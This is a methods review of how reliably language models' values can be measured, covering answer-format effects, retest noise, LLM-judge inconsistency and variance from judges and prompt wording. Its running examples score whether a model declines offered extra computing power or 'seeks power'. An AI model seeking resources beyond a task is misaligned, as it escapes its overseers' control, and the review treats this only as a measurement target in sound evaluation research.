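Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much the answer format affects claims about the cultural values of language models. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the direction of the scale in some prompts, and in others asked for the text of the option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's average by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on the four-point scale the questions used. A claim that a model's values are closer to one country's than another's could therefore depend on the direction of the scale.

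The researchers also measured values indirectly, by having the models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models to reason before rating the letters moved the average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same request moved the preference about hierarchy by only 0.015. Having the models rate each letter separately, instead of comparing the two, moved preferences by at most 0.17.

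Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Their study made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of countries with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries got the same score.

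Either format could misrepresent the model's values. The neutral answers may reflect a real view that lives are equal, or training to avoid controversial statements. The forced choices may reveal a preference that doesn't appear when a neutral option is available, or exaggerate a tiny difference by turning it into a ranking. A study over time would face the same ambiguity. If an update changed how often a model chose the neutral option but not its forced choices, only the format with a neutral option would register a change in values.

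Changing how researchers extract the answer does not solve the problem either. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on World Values Survey questions: reading the probability of each option's label, reading the probability of the whole answer text, and sampling replies. When the prompt style, the option labels and the order of those labels were varied, the answers varied widely under all three methods. Sampling a few replies also loses information about less likely answers. If one of two options has a probability of 10% at temperature 1, five samples at temperature 0.7 will miss it 81% of the time.

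### Everyday conflicts, with the baseline measured first

Of these experiments, the March 2026 study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva most directly compares the effect of rewording with ordinary retest noise. They first gave the four models each of their 2,939 Reddit conflicts three times in identical words. They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 11 altered versions of each conflict and collected 129,156 further verdicts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the most common of the three original verdicts. Two people checked 100 altered texts and agreed that all kept the central conflict.

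There were three kinds of alteration:

- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as a remark that the weather was warm.
- Point-of-view changes retold the story without the forum's jargon, either in the first person or in the third.
- Persuasion cues added a line meant to influence the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasion cues 10.8% and point-of-view changes 24.3%. The paper concludes that the flip rate for surface edits is largely within the noise floor, which ranges from 4% to 13% depending on the model.

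The noise floor and the flip rate count different things, however. The floor is the share of conflicts on which any of three repeats disagreed. A flip compares one new verdict with the majority of three, which gives chance fewer opportunities. As in the estimate for Madur's scenarios, let *p* be the probability of the model's usual verdict, with one other verdict the rest of the time, and *m* the probability that the usual verdict wins the majority of three. A single new verdict then differs from the majority with probability

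$$m(1-p) + (1-m)p$$

When the model is nearly certain, this is about a third of the rate at which three repeats disagree, rising to two-thirds when the model is evenly split. The table's estimates of how many flips chance alone would produce are based on these fractions.

| Model | Any of three repeats differed | Flips expected from chance | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view changes |
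|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

Chance can explain all of DeepSeek's flips after surface edits, but less than half of GPT-4.1's. Across the four models, surface edits seem to have changed between 2% and 5% of verdicts beyond those that would have changed on a repeat run. The effect is small but larger than the paper suggests. Some of it may be reasonable, because not every surface edit was trivial. One removed the narrator's height and weight from a dilemma about body image.

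Chance would account for at most a third of the flips in any of the four models, so it can't explain the effect of the point-of-view changes. But the change of viewpoint may not be the main cause. The Reddit posts were already in the first person, and the first-person versions mostly replaced the forum's jargon, for example by asking "Am I at fault?" instead of using the forum's abbreviation. They still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person versions, which also changed the viewpoint, flipped 27.3%, only 6 points more. The models also received instructions adapted to each format, so the story was not the only thing that changed. Much of the instability could come from removing the signs that the text was a forum post, since the forum's users have their own habits of assigning blame.

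Persuasion cues are a doubtful test of stability because they add information. If most people who heard a story thought the narrator overreacted, a careful judge might reasonably take that into account. Cues of this sort raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. Having the narrator insist on being right was meant to lower that share, but it raised it by 1.9 points.

Models flipped their verdicts after edits more often on conflicts where their answers also varied more across identical prompts. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, though the paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. A researcher can therefore find many of the fragile items by repeating the original wording before writing any variants.

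Changing the instructions also changed verdicts, even when the story stayed the same. In a test on 100 unaltered conflicts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task, changed 22.5%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits, because the researchers chose equal numbers of conflicts from four kinds of verdict. The sample therefore had a smaller share of verdicts that blamed the other person, which were the most stable kind and made up more than half of the full collection. But even if repeats disagreed twice as often on the 100 conflicts as on the full collection, chance would change only about 11% of verdicts.

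When the researchers sent only the story, without the instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and the models often gave practical advice without blaming anyone. Part of this change may come from errors by the model that sorted the free-form advice into verdicts, since two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time. Sorting errors are unlikely to explain all of the fall in blame, because two people agreed on 88.7% of replies when they only had to say whether a reply blamed the narrator.

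### Noise around a value, or no single value

Some researchers treat the variation between wordings as measurement error. On this view, a model has a fairly stable preference, and each wording shifts its answer slightly in one direction or the other. Rewording should then matter mostly on items where the model is nearly undecided, the errors should go in both directions, and different sets of wordings should give about the same average.

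Khan and colleagues instead call the answers "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". If they are right, changing the format should shift many answers in the same direction, and a model's values in one format should poorly predict its values in another. Röttger and colleagues similarly recommend making claims about particular uses of a model rather than about its values in general.

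Small rewordings behave mostly like noise. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, surface edits moved verdicts about equally in both directions and mainly affected conflicts where the model's verdicts were already unstable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, in choices between financial gambles, the order of the options mattered mainly when the two were almost equally attractive to the model.

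Changes of format fit the second view better, because both the fall in blame from 38.2% to 9.2% and GPT-4o's move to the neutral option are shifts in one direction. Chetvergov and colleagues compared how each model ranked the ten Schwartz values in different formats. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and forced choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and free-text answers, and 0.04 between the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and free-text answers. The researchers treat the free-text results as tentative, partly because different methods of scoring the same reply often disagreed.

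Still, in the 17 configurations with enough data, models tended to choose the response they had earlier rated higher, and did so in all four collections of situations. The median rate was about 70%, compared with 50% by chance. The evidence suggests that preferences partly carry over from one format to another, most reliably between similar formats.

Averaging over variants cannot settle the dispute by itself. If a researcher randomly splits 20 mixed variants into two halves, their averages will tend to agree whichever view is right, because both halves contain the same mix of formats. A more informative test separates the formats, for example by comparing the average over ten phrasings of a rating question with the average over ten phrasings of a forced choice. If wording adds only noise, both averages should rank the values in the same order, apart from an error that shrinks as the researcher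 adds phrasings. If the rankings still differ after many phrasings, the difference is due to the format.

An average over formats also depends on how many variants of each format the researcher includes. Weighting the two blame rates above equally gives 23.7%, while giving the structured prompt three times the weight gives 31%. More data cannot show which mixture is correct, because that depends on how people will use the model.

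Averaging can also hide the absence of any preference. If the test presents each item in both orders, a model that always picks option A will decline extra power in exactly half of its answers, and so will a model that consistently declines it on half of the items. Reporting how often the model made the same decision about power in both orders separates the two cases. But a stable measurement can still be uninformative, as Shen and colleagues point out. A method that gave every option the same probability whatever the question would be perfectly robust and would reveal nothing about the model.

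A study over time can measure change without resolving the dispute, because the average over a fixed set of variants is well defined on both dates, but it is less certain what the change means. A change in the model's values is a plausible explanation if the score moves in the same direction for ratings, forced choices and free text. If it moves in only one format, the update may only have changed how the model handles that format, and an average over all the formats would hide this.

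## Experiments that score the same answer again

In free-text value tests, the judge that scores the replies adds noise. Averaging several ratings of the same reply reduces this noise but leaves the judge's consistent errors. Those errors can look like a change in values if a study replaces its judge or an updated model writes in a new style.

Most experiments on repeat scoring used essays, summaries, chatbot answers or arithmetic, so they are more useful for understanding how judge noise works than for estimating its size on value questions. The exception is Kaplan, who rescored replies to his self-interest questions as part of a test with planted changes.

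### Why replies about values are hard to score

A judge scoring replies to a question about whether to accept extra computing power has only the researcher's description of the categories to go by, because the question has no answer key, as an arithmetic problem would. Many replies fall between the categories.

Suppose a task needs ten hours of computing time and the user offers the model a hundred. The model replies, "Ten hours should be enough, so I'd probably leave the rest. If you need this quickly, though, some extra time would help." The table shows how a judge might score this reply 100 times, first with Kaplan's three categories, where only declining counts, and then on a scale from 1 (takes all the extra time) to 7 (plainly declines it).

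| Scoring | 100 ratings of the same reply | Average, from 0 to 1 | Standard deviation, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 55 declines, 40 hedges, 5 seeks | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Seven-point rating | 25 fours, 50 fives, 25 sixes | 0.67 | 0.12 |

A small doubt about the reply can change the category score by a full point, so that score is about four times as noisy as the seven-point rating. If an update replaced this hedge with a plain refusal, the average category score would rise by 0.45, slightly less than one standard deviation of a single rating, while the seven-point average would rise by 0.33, nearly three standard deviations. The seven-point scale has this advantage only if the judge uses its middle values consistently.

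Refusals to answer cause a different problem, because a reply such as "I'm an AI and have no preferences about resources" neither takes the extra time nor turns it down. Suppose an update raises the share of such replies from 5% to 15%, and the model declines the extra time in 80% of the other replies both before and after. The score falls from 76% to 68% if the researcher counts refusals as failures to decline, but stays at 80% if the researcher leaves them out. The researcher cannot learn which rule is right by rescoring the replies, and so has to choose one before the first wave and report the share of refusals separately.

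### Separating judge noise from answer noise

A single rating of a fresh answer varies for two reasons: the model may write something different, and the judge may score it differently. Two steps separate them:

1. Store an answer and have the judge score it several times. The text is fixed, so any spread comes from the judge.
2. Have the model answer the same item several times in fresh conversations, and have the judge score each answer once. This spread includes both sources.

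If the scoring and the answers vary independently, the variance of single ratings of fresh answers is the sum of the two variances. Subtracting the variance of repeated ratings of the same stored answer leaves the variance due to the answers. For example, if single ratings of fresh answers have a variance of 1.7 on a seven-point scale and repeated ratings of stored answers have a variance of 0.5, the answers account for 1.2.

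For the first step, the researcher should rescore a random sample of stored answers several times each, then average the variances of their scores. One answer is not enough because the judge may be noisier on some answers than on others. A plain refusal might get a 7 every time, which would suggest that the judge has no noise, while the hedged reply about computing time would suggest a lot of noise.

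With *K* answers to an item and *J* ratings of each, the standard error of the item's average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}/J}{K}}$$

Extra ratings reduce only the judge's part, while extra answers reduce both parts.

| Design | Ratings needed | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer, rated 12 times | 12 | 1.11 |
| 4 answers, each rated 3 times | 12 | 0.58 |
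| 12 answers, each rated once | 12 | 0.38 |
| 12 answers, each rated 3 times | 36 | 0.34 |

For the same number of ratings, rating new answers is always at least as good as rating old ones again. Repeated ratings are worthwhile only when answers are expensive to produce, or when the judge is much noisier than the model. A null test that collects new answers and scores each once includes noise from both the model and the judge, so a researcher who only wants the noise floor doesn't need to separate them.

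*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses the first step to study quality scores. Two small open models rate every reply three times from 0 to 100, and the study records how often all three scores are identical. This measure is strict for such a fine scale, since ratings of 71, 72 and 71 count as inconsistent even though the difference would hardly affect an average over many replies. The variance of the ratings is more useful for calculating a detectable change.

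### Two judges, fifty ratings each

The experiment with the most repetitions, in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), had models rate the quality of answers. It used 29 questions, two of them about ethics, with two good answers to each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10, at temperature 1. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the ratings due to real differences between answers, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

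These figures are low partly because the answers were so similar. Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4. Repeated ratings of one question had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. With the same noise, the intraclass correlation would be 0.92 if the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, as they might on a value test where the model seizes power in some answers and declines it in others.

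Yagubyan also reports that 44.7% of the variance in scores lay within questions and calls it random noise, but it probably includes some real differences between the two answers to a question or between the two judges. The two intraclass correlations imply noise of 42% and 23%, and a combined figure should lie between them. The estimate of 0.60 points for the noise is therefore probably too high.

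Even judge noise of 0.60 points would not prevent a value test from detecting moderate changes. With 40 items, each answered and rated once per wave, judge noise alone would give a minimum detectable change of 2.8 × 0.60 × √(2/40), or 0.38 points on the ten-point scale. Variation in the answers would raise this minimum. Ratings near the top of a scale have little room to vary, so judge noise could be larger for replies rated near the middle.

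Yagubyan also had the judges choose the better answer in each pair 50 times. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's choices and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's most common choice for that question. The rates varied widely between questions, with medians of only 4% and 6%, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. On the two ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never changed its choice, while GPT-4.1-mini did so 27% of the time. Two questions are too few to say whether judges are less consistent on ethics.

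The choices are weaker evidence of judge noise than the ratings, because Yagubyan presented the two answers in random order. Even a deterministic judge would change its choice in about half of the trials if it always preferred the answer that came first. At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the serving system, but a preference for one position would also persist at temperature zero. One question still had a rate of 50%, as such a preference would produce.

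### Agreement beyond chance

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, used three open models as judges of text quality and ran each three times on identical prompts. In one test, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

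$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. A common standard for good agreement is 0.8.

| Judge | Consistency of summaries | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. It was more consistent on summaries, where the question was more definite. A judge's verdicts may therefore vary more when a value test asks for an overall impression of a model's character than when it asks whether the model accepted a specific offer.

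Correcting for chance matters when one label is much more common than the rest. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which scored safety, a topic closer to values, found that raw agreement was high only because judges called most replies "safe". Individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves, but different judges often disagreed. The paper suggests that judges are better at detecting clear signs of unsafe behavior than at evaluating replies whose meaning depends on context, as it does in many hedged replies about values.

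But alpha does not give the noise floor, because it also depends on how the labels are split. Suppose a judge labels stored replies twice as "declines" or "does not decline", and changes its label on 5% of them. If the labels are evenly split, chance would produce 50% disagreement, and alpha is 0.90. If 95% of the labels are "declines", chance would produce only 9.5% disagreement, and alpha is 0.47. In both cases the judge adds the same noise to the score, with a variance for a single label of half the disagreement rate, or 0.025.

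In the earlier example of 40 items, each with an 80% chance of a "yes", single answers had a variance of 0.16. If a judge of this kind contributed 0.025 of that variance, a perfectly consistent judge would lower the minimum detectable change from 25 points to 23. The low alpha would matter more to a researcher studying the rare replies individually, because many of those labels would change on a second reading.

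### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging four ratings of one reply halves the judge's random error but doesn't reduce errors the judge repeats. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured both kinds of error by having 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model graded every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000, at temperature 0.7.

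When one judge graded one essay repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging the three grades reduced this to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the essays 189 points lower on average than the human graders had, and repeating the grading did not change that gap. The judges also differed in which essays they favored, with a standard deviation of about 59 points, and repeated grading by one judge does not reduce this either. The human grades came from practice websites and contain errors of their own, so the 189-point gap does not measure how far Sonnet's grades were from the correct ones.

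Taking a majority vote has the same limit. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with reference labels. When Qwen3 models voted repeatedly on the same pair, their errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so a judge that was wrong once was nearly always wrong again. The judges were highly repeatable, since correlations this high imply that two votes on the same pair would differ at most 3% of the time.

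The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote and 48.2% with five. This small gain is weak evidence of correlated errors, because a judge that is right less than half the time gains nothing from voting even if its errors are independent. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 43%. The full set of juries provides better evidence: predictions that assumed independent errors missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that allowed for the correlation.

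Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges were less repeatable, and voting helped them more. Taking the majority vote of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs, although the researchers conclude that it hurts accuracy. A judge without sampling was therefore about as accurate as one ordinary run, and less accurate than a vote of three.

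### A perfect coefficient from a poor judge

A judge can give the same scores every time and still be wrong. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a pilot study in which a judge scored 20 short answers twice and gave each answer the same score both times, for a reliability coefficient of 1.000. A very inaccurate judge would get the same coefficient if it repeated its scores exactly. So would a program that labelled every reply "declines", if the formula treats complete agreement as perfect.

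Repeating one prompt also cannot reveal variation due to the wording of the judge's instructions. *Three Ways* simulates a judge that always gives the same score under a given wording but different scores under different wordings. A repeat test would find no noise in this judge. A design with three wordings recovers the variance due to wording on average, with a mean estimate of 0.177, but estimates from single studies had a standard deviation of 0.183.

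Real judges react to wording. Yagubyan wrote a second version of the instructions, with the same meaning but a different opening and a request to work step by step, and tested both versions on ten questions with two judges. The judge's most common choice changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Chance explains perhaps one of the five, because a majority of 20 trials matched the majority of 50 trials 97% of the time. The request to work step by step may have changed more than the wording.

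Sunkavalli paraphrased the grading instructions in two languages and ranked the judges from harshest to most lenient under each version. About 5% of pairs of judges swapped order in Portuguese, compared with about 22% in English. Rewording a judge's instructions between waves of a study could therefore shift the scores even if the judge and the answers stay the same.

### Two preregistered failures

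*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports on two campaigns that made 52,988 request attempts in total. Zhu and Zhang had planned to study whether a judge could tell if a partial solution would reach the right answer, but they never got that far because the judge failed the reliability checks they had fixed in advance. The judge scored the correctness of arithmetic, not values.

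In the first campaign, a model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic tasks. The judge, run at temperature zero, read part of each solution and gave the probability that its final answer was correct. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session and ranked the four solutions by probability each time. They required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the first and second rankings. The median was 0.400 across 31 groups of four, although the probabilities themselves changed by a median of only 0.0067, below the limit of 0.03.

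The second campaign used a different judging task, in which the judge ranked ten solutions without giving probabilities. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of the requests, byte for byte, and required the full ranking to match in 99% of cases. It matched in 78 of the 100. Every request had succeeded, and the model name and other information returned by the provider had not changed.

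Zhu and Zhang name three mechanisms:

- The judge was biased by the labels. In an early version of the first task, it answered A or B, and one letter meant "correct". When they swapped the meanings, the rankings tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.632. They then asked each question both ways and averaged the results, much as researchers average over both orders of the options in a value test.
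- Many solutions were almost equally good in the judge's estimation, so tiny changes in probability altered their order.
- The serving system returned different output for identical input. A ranking makes this variation more visible, because one swap between neighbors changes the whole order.

Follow-up experiments showed that waiting a day had not caused the second failure. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the 100 requests five times on each of two days, the full order matched in 80.5% of cases within a day and 80.0% between days. For models from four providers, the full order matched within a day in 74% to 88% of cases.

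They also ran an open model on their own server, with kernels designed to give the same result regardless of batch size. Among well-formed replies, the order matched in 98.7% of cases on a quiet server and 89.3% on a busy one. Although Thinking Machines Lab had obtained 1,000 identical replies with kernels of this kind, researchers should check that such a system repeats its output under load. The experiment shows that a busy server can cause this much variation, but not that load caused the variation at the four providers.

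### How much near-equal candidates explain

Most of the first failure came from solutions with nearly equal probabilities. With four solutions, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, so without ties a group could reach 0.90 only by repeating its order exactly. The two closest solutions in a typical group differed in probability by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far less than the judge's probabilities usually changed between repeats, so their order was close to random.

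Swapping the closest pair would still leave a correlation of 0.8, so it can't explain a median of 0.400. The gap between the highest and lowest of the four probabilities matters more, and it was typically 0.0114. Repeats moved a probability by a median of 0.0067, and by more than 0.08 in the most variable 5% of cases, so even the best and worst solutions could change places.

In about 84% of the tasks, the four solutions were all correct or all wrong, so there was nothing to rank. Agreement was highest when the judge had read half of each solution, with a median correlation of 0.769, and was zero when it had read a quarter or all of it. Zhu and Zhang suggest that the solutions had not yet diverged after a quarter, and that at the end the judge could see the answers and gave all the correct ones nearly the same probability.

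More sampling would not have made the test pass. In a simulation with 500 samples per judgment (748,000 calls in total), the median correlation rose only to 0.57, and the test failed in all 500 simulated attempts. No number of samples can rank exact ties, which appeared in 12 of 32 groups.

The second failure is less clear. Near-ties don't create variation by themselves, but here they magnified variation from the serving system. Of the 22 rankings that changed, 11 differed by a single swap between neighbors. The top choice was the same in 95 of 100 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. This pattern is consistent with the candidates being nearly equal. But the judge returned only an order, so the data don't show how close the ten solutions were or how many rankings would have matched with clearer differences.

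Most of these swaps would barely change the result of a value study that averages ratings over 40 items, but a study that ranks a model's values and requires the exact order to repeat could fail in the same way. Zhu and Zhang advise running a small pilot to measure the noise and the gaps between candidates before setting any threshold. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither threshold was reachable.

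They also tested the judge on solutions with errors of known size. It ranked the correct solution above an incorrect one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the error. Within each type of error, however, larger errors were mostly no easier to detect. For one type, the judge preferred the correct solution only a third of the time when the error was large. Similarly, a judge of values might be able to distinguish refusing from accepting even if its ratings don't measure how firmly a model refuses.

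### Judge errors that cancel between waves

A judge's general severity cancels between waves if it shifts every seven-point rating by the same amount. With yes-or-no labels, a steady judge can still shrink a real change. If it wrongly accepts a share *a* of the replies that do not decline, and wrongly rejects a share *r* of those that do, then

$$\text{measured change} = (1 - a - r) \times \text{true change}$$

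In *Three Ways*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether short science answers contained particular statements. It marked 10.4% of the absent statements as present and 0.1% of the present statements as absent. With the same error rates on a value test, a true change of 10 points would appear as 9. With error rates of 20% in both directions, it would appear as 6. The judge would not create a change where none existed in either case, as long as its error rates stayed the same.

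### A replaced judge

If a study changes its judge between waves, the difference in severity between the two judges becomes part of the measured change. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company on the same Brazilian essays. The last column converts the shifts to a scale from 1 to 7.

| Change of judge | Shift, out of 1,000 | Equivalent shift, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
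| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.11 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.43 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. In the earlier example with 12 answers per item, each rated once, a 40-item test would have a minimum detectable change of about 0.24 points if the update affected all items equally. Four of the five shifts from changing the judge would exceed that, even though the essays stayed the same. The shifts may be larger or smaller on value questions.

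Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the full text of every answer. After the second wave, one judge can score the answers from both waves together, in random order and with the dates hidden. The original judge may no longer be available, as happened during Sunkavalli's study when the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4. In that case, its replacement can rescore the first wave.

When rescoring every answer costs too much, rescoring a fixed set of stored answers can still reveal a shift. Sunkavalli estimates that grading 20 essays with both judges would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. Subtracting the average shift is not always enough, because the shift can vary with the quality of the essay. On two of four sets of English essays, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and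 harsh to strong ones, and on another set the pattern was reversed. The stored answers should therefore cover the whole range of answers the test produces.

A provider can also change a judge model without changing its name, and the system identifiers it returns are a poor way to detect this. Zhu and Zhang received 19 different identifiers from OpenAI in one day. Rankings matched in 85.4% of comparisons between requests with the same identifier and in 88.4% of comparisons between requests with different identifiers. Scoring the same stored answers again at each wave directly tests whether the judge has changed.

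### Ceilings and changes of style

Even with the same judge for both waves, scores can't rise if they start at the top of the scale. The noise floor is then low, as it is for a questionnaire item that a model always answers with a 5, but the measure can't detect an increase. For example, if plain refusals of extra power already get the top score of 7, the judge can't score them higher when an update makes them firmer. Researchers can check for this ceiling by counting how many first-wave replies get the highest rating.

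A judge's bias can also depend on how a reply is written. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless padding to answers and measured how much it swayed the judges. The bias score was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so stronger judges were less affected but still showed some bias. They tested preferences between answers, but a judge of values might also mistake a longer explanation for a firmer commitment.

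Suppose a judge rates long refusals 0.3 points higher than short ones on the seven-point scale. If an update makes all of a model's refusals longer, the score rises by 0.3 even though the model turns down the same offers. A null test will not reveal this bias, because both of its samples come from one model with one style. The researcher can test for it by rewriting stored answers to be longer or shorter, checking that each still makes the same decision, and having the judge score both versions.

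## Experiments that vary several sources at once

When researchers vary the judge, the wording and the items in one experiment, the choice of judge often adds more error than the wording of its instructions or the randomness of its ratings. But the ranking of sources by error depends on the experiment's design, so the percentage of error attributed to a source in one study seldom applies to another. None of these experiments used a value questionnaire, though the closest had judges rate the safety or political leaning of texts.

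### A two-by-two example

In a crossed design, every judge scores every reply several times under every wording. Suppose two judges read the same 100 replies about extra power under two wordings of the scoring instructions. The table gives the share of replies that each judge labels as declining.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Wording B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
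| Average | 75% | 85% | 80% |

Each judge's average is 5 points from the overall average. The two wordings have the same average, so wording has no main effect, meaning no effect after averaging over judges. But switching from wording A to wording B raises Judge 1's score by 10 points and lowers Judge 2's by 10. This interaction between judge and wording puts every cell 5 points from its judge's average. The squared deviations average 25 for the judges and 25 for the interaction, so each accounts for half of the variation in the table.

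A researcher would conclude that wording matters a great deal if they had only Judge 1's scores, and not at all if they looked only at the averages.

Researchers need to repeat the measurements because a 5-point deviation in one cell could also be due to chance. If Judge 1 scores the replies again under wording A and gets 71%, the interaction is probably real. If the second score is 80%, much of the deviation may be noise. With more judges, wordings and items, researchers fit a statistical model that estimates all the components together.

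### Safety ratings from three judges

Messing applied this design to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium he is affiliated with. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, had answered 36 prompts about hazards such as hate speech and self-harm, producing 141 usable replies. Three judge models labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The full design had five wordings of the judges' instructions and eight repeats.

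The judges called 94% of the replies safe, and most of the variation came from borderline cases. The first column of figures below gives Messing's current results, which differ from those in earlier versions of the paper. The other two columns are calculated from the first.

| Source | 141 items, 5 wordings, 3 judges | 141 items, 1 wording, 1 judge | 40 items, 5 wordings, 3 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
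| Judge | 43.8% | 33% | 22% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% | 5% | 38% |
| Judge by item | 16.7% | 13% | 30% |
| Judge by wording | 12.4% | 47% | 6% |
| Everything else | 6.3% | 2% | 3% |

These are shares of the variance of the average safety score. Each component is already divided by the number of items, wordings or judges that the design averages over, so the shares change with the design. Messing's percentages appear to describe the full design, because interpreting them that way reproduces the savings he projects for smaller designs. The calculated columns keep "everything else" at its original size because the paper does not give enough detail to rescale it.

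The main effect of wording was under 0.5% because, as in the two-by-two example, a new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, and these changes averaged out across the panel. They can't average out with a single judge and a single wording, the usual arrangement, and the interaction between judge and wording becomes the largest source of error. With only 40 items, the choice of items becomes a larger source of error than the choice of judge.

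Repeat ratings by the same judge also contributed less than 0.5%. A judge's repeat ratings of a single reply varied a good deal, but this noise averages out over items, wordings, judges and repeats. The noise also depended on the topic. The variance of repeated labels was 0.001 for replies giving specialized advice and 0.033 for replies about sex crimes, so a noise estimate from one topic could be far too low for another.

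Messing projected the standard error for 360 possible designs. With the same 141 items, using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would lower it by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Using fewer items and more judges could lower the standard error by 9% at no extra cost.

On the safety test and a test of political leaning, standard errors that ignored variation from judges and wording were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A reported margin of error of 2 points should therefore be between 4 and 7 points.

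The size of the judge component is uncertain because it is estimated from only three judges. If they were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for the variance between judges would run from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. Messing dropped each judge in turn, and the three judge-related components still made up 68% to 83% of the variance, compared with 73% for the full panel. This shows that no single judge caused the result, but it provides little evidence about judges outside the panel.

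### Political leaning and factual questions

In the political application, described in the paper's appendix, models rated political leaning and nine human annotators provided a baseline. Rating how conservative a text is is more like scoring values than detecting a dangerous reply is. Messing found that judges tended to disagree on both political leaning and safety, and he attributes this to vague concepts. If he is right, judges should also disagree about whether a model "seeks power".

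Messing's experiment with the knowledge test MMLU needed no judge because the questions are multiple-choice. Differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance, and all the wording terms together made up only 2.7%. The 2.7% figure leaves out one faulty prompt, and including it raised the wording terms to 70%. The appendix also gives 28.5% for two wording terms in what seems to be the same 200-question test, a figure that may be left over from an earlier version.

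The share of variance attributed to each source also depends on the measurement scale. When Messing refitted the MMLU data with a model designed for yes-or-no outcomes, the share for wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, although questions were the largest source on both scales.

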